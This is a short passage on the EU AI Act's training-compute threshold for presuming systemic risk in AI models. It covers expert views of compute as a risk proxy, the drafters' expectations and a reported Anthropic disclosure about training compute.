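The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so falls under the rules, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Koessler and colleagues consider training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk but a useful first filter, because companies can measure it early. The chairs who drafted the chapter expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the compute threshold might soon stop serving that purpose. Raising the threshold tenfold to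 exclude weaker models would also have excluded some of the most capable ones. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations.
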